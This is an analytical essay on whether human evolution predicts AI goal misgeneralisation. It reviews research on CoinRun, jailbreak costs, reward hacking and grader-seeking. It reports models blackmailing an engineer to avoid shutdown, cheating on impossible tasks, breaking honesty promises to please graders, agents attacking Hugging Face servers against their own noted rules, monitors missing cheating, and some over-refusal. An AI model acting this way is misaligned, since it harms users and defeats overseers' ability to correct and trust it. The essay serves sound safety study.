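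Another difference is that language models learn what people mean by "helpful" or "honest" from text, before developers begin to reward particular answers. People took thousands of years to develop the idea of fitness, and their motives had already formed by then. Human genes contain no such idea, so evolution could hardly have instilled it as a goal. This difference weakens the parallel with contraception, but the problem remains, because a model that can describe its developers' intentions need not act on them.

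### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, disputes the first premise. He argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. Selection favours long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones. In some bacteria it favours making a toxin and its antidote at some times and neither at others. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program whose training always rewarded it for winning at the board game Go. Evolution never trained a mind that consistently, so he thinks we can learn little from human evolution about an AI that developers train on one explicit goal from the start.

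His critics reply that the contrast is only a difference in description. Selecting for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat amounts to selecting for one rule, "grow long fur if it is cold", and selecting for a full list of such rules for every environment would be the same as selecting for fitness. Humans do not follow the full list because a brain that could calculate fitness would have needed a lot of resources and been prone to error. If so, a limit on complexity caused the gap, and AI training may have a similar limit, because it too favours the simplest solution that fits the examples. One critic also doubts that AlphaGo has a single drive to win, and expects it to have many tactics that cover the usual situations. Nobody has settled this by examining the network.

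Sotala shares the view of fitness held by Symons and by Tooby and Cosmides. But even if the first premise, about what selection optimised for, is revised, it is still true that people's drives no longer bring the results that made them spread, which is the second premise.

Sotala distinguishes a weak version of the argument, in which behaviour may drift by an unknown amount in new conditions, from a strong version, in which the human record leads us to expect catastrophic drift by default. He accepts the weak version but thinks that most human drives still work much as they did. People still want children, admire courage, make art and explore. Modern readers understand the characters in Homer, and an ancient listener would probably cheer for the doctors who eradicated smallpox.

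A critic answers that the same abstract drives can cause completely different actions, so recognisable motives do not guarantee the consequences people have come to rely on. Curiosity once led people to test which plants were edible and later to launch rockets. People with such drives did nothing towards eradicating smallpox for almost all of history, then eradicated it within a few generations.

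Evidence on fertility partly supports each side. Americans still say their ideal family is larger than the one they have, as Sotala's view would predict. He also suggests that the fall in birth rates is too recent to matter much, but in France it began more than two centuries ago. However, a change that took many generations looks very different from a sudden left turn.

### Do human numbers show success?

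Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite lesson from the human case. He measures evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. The feared AI disaster is an outcome worth nothing to the people who built the AI. The equivalent for evolution would be a species that became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. Cannell argues that if this were common, archaeologists would have found the ruins of other intelligent species, and they have not.

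Commenters objected that natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. One described a hypothetical gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to the whole species even if the species then dies out. A gene with the reverse effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. Measured by relative success, a person who could raise five children and has one is failing, however large the world population is.

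Cannell replied that humans are not an evolutionary failure by any reasonable measure, so the exact measure does not matter. He also argued that selection among groups holds such harmful genes in check. His critics think selection among groups is much weaker than selection within a species. They also accuse him of starting from a striking result and then declaring that it was the goal.

The missing ruins are weak evidence in any case. They may be missing because intelligent species seldom die out in this way, or because no other species on Earth ever reached the stage at which it could happen. Cannell acknowledges a related problem, which is that if the failure were too common, nobody would be here to discuss it. His figures do show that people with badly matched motives can still multiply for a very long time, so the third premise should not be read as a prediction of immediate collapse.

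Other commenters pointed out that natural selection is still operating. Low-fertility groups shrink relative to high-fertility groups such as the Amish, so later generations may want children more. The failure would eventually correct itself, but only with many varied groups and enough time for some to replace others.

### A designer who chooses the drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, offers a version of the argument that does not rely on natural selection. He doesn't find the evolution analogy useful here and accepts that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. He imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans on the savannah about 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and chooses sensible rewards, making injury hurt and sugar taste good, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans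 on the savannah, adjusts the design and then leaves them alone.

Byrnes says she would be surprised by how some humans turned out. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or about particular tattoos. Some dislike the drives she gave them and change them, for example by taking Ozempic to control their hunger. Others satisfy an urge to explore by playing video games indoors. She had full control over the rewards, as Pope says developers have, but did not foresee what her humans would want once they could invent things.

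The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives a partial answer by arguing that aliens who studied ancestral humans could have predicted that technologically advanced humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, not about the frequency of their genes. Ev could have predicted this too, though she could hardly have predicted Jupiter. How much the unforeseen details matter depends on how much harm they do, which Byrnes's example does not measure.

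Ev also never intervenes after the start, while developers can watch a system and retrain it. Byrnes expects that some AI systems will eventually act, invent things and build new systems without detailed human approval, so his disagreement with Pope is largely about how long people will keep supervising. The thought experiment shows that choosing the rewards is not enough to predict the result, but it doesn't test how well continued correction would work.

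### Which objections depend on the cause

The human examples have different causes, which affects the third and fourth premises most. Contraception and artificial sweeteners give many users something they knowingly want, while companies select products such as Oreos and Doritos based on taste tests and sales. If this selection by snack makers did much of the damage, Soares's example poorly illustrates what a technological upgrade does by itself. The contraception example has a different weakness, because families began to shrink long before modern methods were available.

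| Objection | Does it depend on why motives fail? |
|---|---|
| **Each lifetime is a fresh training run** (Pope) | No. People learn to like a food in the same way whether or not a company tuned it. |
| **Developers control rewards and data** (Pope) | Partly. They control training, but other people may choose what the system meets afterwards. |
| **Breeding is a better comparison** | No. It concerns how developers select, not what happened to humans later. |
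| **Fitness was never the target** (Sotala) | No. It is a claim about natural selection. |
| **Most drives still work as before** (Sotala) | Yes. The drift that new conditions cause by themselves is smaller if exploiters caused much of it. |
| **Human numbers show success** (Cannell) | No. The count is the same whatever lies behind obesity or low fertility. |
| **An observer could have predicted what people would want** | Yes. A taste for sugar is easier to foresee than the product that a long search will find. |

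The last row also applies to ice cream. An observer on the savannah could have predicted that people would like sweet, fatty food, but could not easily have predicted which recipe they would like best, because cooks and companies had to try many to find it. Some of the unpredictability that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to minds therefore comes from people's later search for better recipes.

The cause also matters for part of Byrnes's thought experiment. People can take Ozempic or read meaning into Jupiter's position without anyone exploiting them, so those surprises would remain without exploitation. Cola and video games come from companies that select for what keeps customers buying or playing. In those cases, part of Ev's error was not foreseeing that some of her humans would study the drives she had given the others.

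## What each answer would imply for AI

The human failures don't share a single cause. Low fertility comes mostly from new conditions and from people's own search for ways to have fewer children, while exploitation could play a small or large part in obesity. Three findings are worth considering separately because each resembles a different way an AI system could fail and favours a different remedy.

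| If evolved motives fail mainly because of | Matching AI situation | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| **New conditions** | A system meets conditions that its training did not cover, and nobody is trying to mislead it. | Broader training, and retraining as conditions change |
| **Outside exploiters** | People or programs search for inputs that the system mishandles. | Making the system robust to attack |
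| **People's own search** | A capable system finds new ways to satisfy the proxies it learned. | Better rewards, and limits on what the system can do without supervision |

### If new conditions are enough

If new conditions alone can make evolved motives fail, the AI counterpart is misgeneralisation after a distribution shift, with no adversary involved.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple video game, CoinRun. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The only reward came from reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end. Novelty caused the failure, since they hadn't searched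 for the positions that would fool the agent most.

Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures require training that is varied enough to teach robust skills and that includes a proxy correlated with the real target during training but not later. They too compare this with human evolution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any kind of machine learning, and adds that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. Couples who use contraception would meet that requirement, because most of them could have more children.

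Good results in training cannot rule out such a failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals may lead to identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. This can happen in language models even when every training example is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this habit, but unevenly.

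A failure in commercial models also seems to have come from a gap in training. In fictional dilemmas, models from the AI company Anthropic sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the dilemmas required the model to act using software tools. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were no use for the users' requests. But the researchers had written the dilemmas to tempt the model, so this isn't a pure case of novelty.

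A finding that novelty is enough in humans would not show how far an AI system will drift, or whether the drift will do much harm. Nor would it show that drift is unpredictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and later trained some of them on a second target. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and found that the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. By giving each object a score, they could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Brown and Young also built a model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history. Small networks in toy mazes are weak evidence about large language models,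 but these results show that unintended goals can follow a pattern.

### How well broader training works

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. But they already knew that the agent was using position as a proxy for the coin, whereas developers of a language model often won't know which proxy their model is using.

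Kutasov and colleagues trained their model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also included reasoning about ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas matched the best results with about a twenty-eighth as much text. This suggests that an approach to ethical problems learned by giving advice can carry over to a model's own actions.

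Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found similar generalisation at OpenAI. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in fields such as health, law and education, and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

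The researchers also trained a model only on conversations about health, and it did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these measures whether a model avoids cheating on impossible programming tasks, and the score rose from 14 to 40 per cent, which is still poor. When the researchers used the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on a representative set of evaluations. The rewards therefore seem to have mattered more than the topics.

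OpenAI tested its own models, partly with its own evaluations, so independent replication would help. The model also refused more everyday requests, 2.7 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent. It may sometimes have detected that it was being tested, but it did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real users.

Retraining has a different weakness. It can select for a system that does well only on the latest training tasks. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that did this. They trained it to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose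 from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, because the model almost always answered as Alice.

The mathematics is simple if each character's behaviour is fixed and training changes only how often it appears. Let character *i* appear with probability

*w*ᵢ = exp(*η*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*η*ⱼ)

where *η*ᵢ is an adjustable number. If *r*ᵢ is the character's average reward on the training tasks, the model's average reward is *J* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Training that follows the gradient of *J* changes *η*ᵢ at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*), so *η*ᵢ rises for characters that do better than average and falls for the others. Behaviour outside the training tasks does not appear anywhere in this formula.

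In another version, the tasks had dates, and training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it poor on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027, so a developer who retrained such a model every year would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail this way, so their results show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

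Earlier training can also affect what a system learns from later training. Brown and Young's agents kept some preference for features of their first target after learning to pursue another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two language models given identical training in good behaviour could adopt different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Early training can therefore help or hinder retraining, depending on its content.

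### If exploiters are needed

If evolved motives mostly coped with new conditions until companies searched for ways to trigger them, the AI counterpart would be a system that behaves as intended in ordinary use, even in unfamiliar conditions, but fails when someone looks for its weaknesses. The human precedent would then be less reason to expect AI goals to go wrong without an attacker. It would not be a reason to expect them to go right, because the CoinRun agent and the language models that learned to choose option A failed without one.

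Jailbreaks are ways of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it found one in every system it tested, although the expert time required is rising for some models. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

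The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated search for jailbreaks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker could find a way to get harmful information from the weakest model for $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, and estimates that finding one with its method would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI doesn't claim that these two models are secure, since it did not try every attack and a skilled attacker could do better.

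AI systems are in some ways easier to exploit than people. An attacker can send a model hundreds of thousands of questions, and a weakness in one copy is usually present in every other copy, but a snack company has to test its recipes on people who differ from one another and get full. However, developers can repair a model much faster than evolution can change human taste, and FAR.AI notes that defences already exist for every type of weakness it found.

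If exploiters cause most failures, developers should search for weaknesses before attackers do, train the model to resist them, and filter its inputs and outputs. These measures can prevent a great deal of harm, but they can leave what the system pursues unchanged, so a filter against malicious messages would not have made the CoinRun agent go for the coin.

### Do exploiters only find existing gaps?

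One objection to separating novelty from exploitation is that exploiters only find gaps that are already there. Sending a message to a finished model doesn't change its weights. If the model gives a harmful answer, it was already capable of doing so, and another user might eventually have sent a similar message by accident. Similarly, no company could sell crisps to people with no taste for salt or fat. On this view, exploiters only affect how soon someone reaches a gap.

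Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give this objection some support. They measured the probability that a request would produce a harmful answer, and found that many requests that seemed to fail had a small chance of succeeding. If the probability for request *i* is *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

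If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one is about 1 per cent after 10,000 requests and 63 per cent after a million. A developer could easily miss the problem in testing and see it soon after release, even if no attacker improved the requests.

Jones and colleagues also found that the highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

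These forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as those in the test, but an exploiter can try entirely different ones. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows about 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, while a billion messages a day for a century would total fewer than 10¹⁴. Most of those combinations are nonsense, but ordinary users might still never send the message that causes a particular failure, especially if the developer replaces the model within a few years.

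Exploiters can also widen a gap by influencing what a system learns. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded a small language model for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. Its rate of harmful answers to new requests disguised the same way rose from 8 per cent before training to 82 per cent after. Anyone able to tamper with a model's rewards might do the same. Ranked feeds can have a similar lasting effect on their users.

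The objection therefore holds for a finished system with a gap that ordinary use would reach, but not for gaps that only a deliberate search would find in time or that exploiters help to create. Even where a gap already exists, it may not be a wrong goal. For example, a jailbroken model may be following the attacker's instructions, as its training taught it to do with most instructions.

### If people's own search does most of the work

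Contraception is the clearest human case of self-directed search. The matching AI system would have learned proxies in training and be capable enough to invent new ways of satisfying them. Of the three situations, this is the closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because the system's own abilities create the new conditions. Blocking attackers wouldn't help, and developers could not train the system on inventions nobody has thought of.

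Greater ability could make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is worth pursuing. A better model of the world would make the system less likely to fail through incompetence, but if its model of what is worth pursuing were wrong, it would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

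People's own search for ways to satisfy their motives often does them no harm, as with couples who want only one child. This should not reassure AI developers, because they and their users are in the position of natural selection and can lose even when the system gets exactly what it pursues.

Still, the human record would not show that AI systems will become dangerous in this way. People's own search also produced stews and ice cream, and no one corrected our ancestors' motives along the way. How much harm an AI system does would depend on its proxies, how much freedom it has to act, and whether its developers notice problems in time.

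### Learning to satisfy the grader

One likely proxy is approval from the grader, the person or program that scores a system's answers during training. A system that pursues approval may do the task well when the grader can judge it accurately but cheat when cheating scores better. During training, its answers may look the same as those of a system that does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that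 they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task** | 40% | 87% |
| **Documents say the grader rewards honesty** | 24% | 9% |

A model that ignored the grader would break its promise about equally often in both conditions. The difference was 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training, so further training made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming evaluations, the upward trend was weaker and varied between tasks. These results come from unfinished versions of one model and do not show how the released o3 behaves.

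A model's response to the documents is more like contraception than like a taste for ice cream. Nobody had rewarded the model for breaking this promise under these invented rules. It combined something it already pursued with a new belief and so acted in a new way.

Broader training may not remove a model's habit of anticipating its grader. In CoinRun, an agent that ran to the end of the level lost reward whenever the coin was somewhere else, so training on those levels could change its behaviour. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader loses no reward, whatever tasks the developers add. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against particular bad behaviour might only update the model's beliefs about what graders reward.

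Højmark and colleagues' test does not show why a model pursues approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or use it as a means to something else. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemers" for systems that do well in training in order to gain power later. His personal estimate was a probability of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed AI would be a schemer if it were somewhat above human level, understood its situation and was trained with standard methods. The test results neither confirm nor refute that estimate.

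Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good principles beforehand protects it from bad rewards. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small public model from OpenAI, to follow written rules, including one against cheating on evaluations, and then rewarded it in programming environments where it could cheat. Without the training in rules, its rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Models with that training also learned to cheat, but they cheated less than the others on written tasks unlike the programming ones.

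In the experiment with disguised harmful requests, the same training in rules slowed the change but did not stop it. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the trained models reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for models without the training. One model described a home-made blade as "just a small weapon".

Giving the models reasons for their rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' results. But the reasons were odd, since one version gave America's lead in AI as the reason to avoid harm, and the model was much smaller than Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues also did not go on to reward their model for breaking its principles. Good reasons may help a model in unfamiliar situations but not protect it from rewards that contradict them.

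Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may have been one factor in a 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did this even though they noted in their reasoning that it was not allowed. The role of training in the incident is uncertain.

If self-directed search is the main problem, the most direct remedy is to reward what developers actually want and remove opportunities to cheat before training begins. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results suggest that this can help well beyond the training tasks. Developers can also change a model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes. Until such tests are reliable, developers can limit what a capable system can do without human approval. Monitoring its reasoning and actions also helps, but Khursheed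 and colleagues found that, after the same rewards, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models trained in the rules than by the original model.
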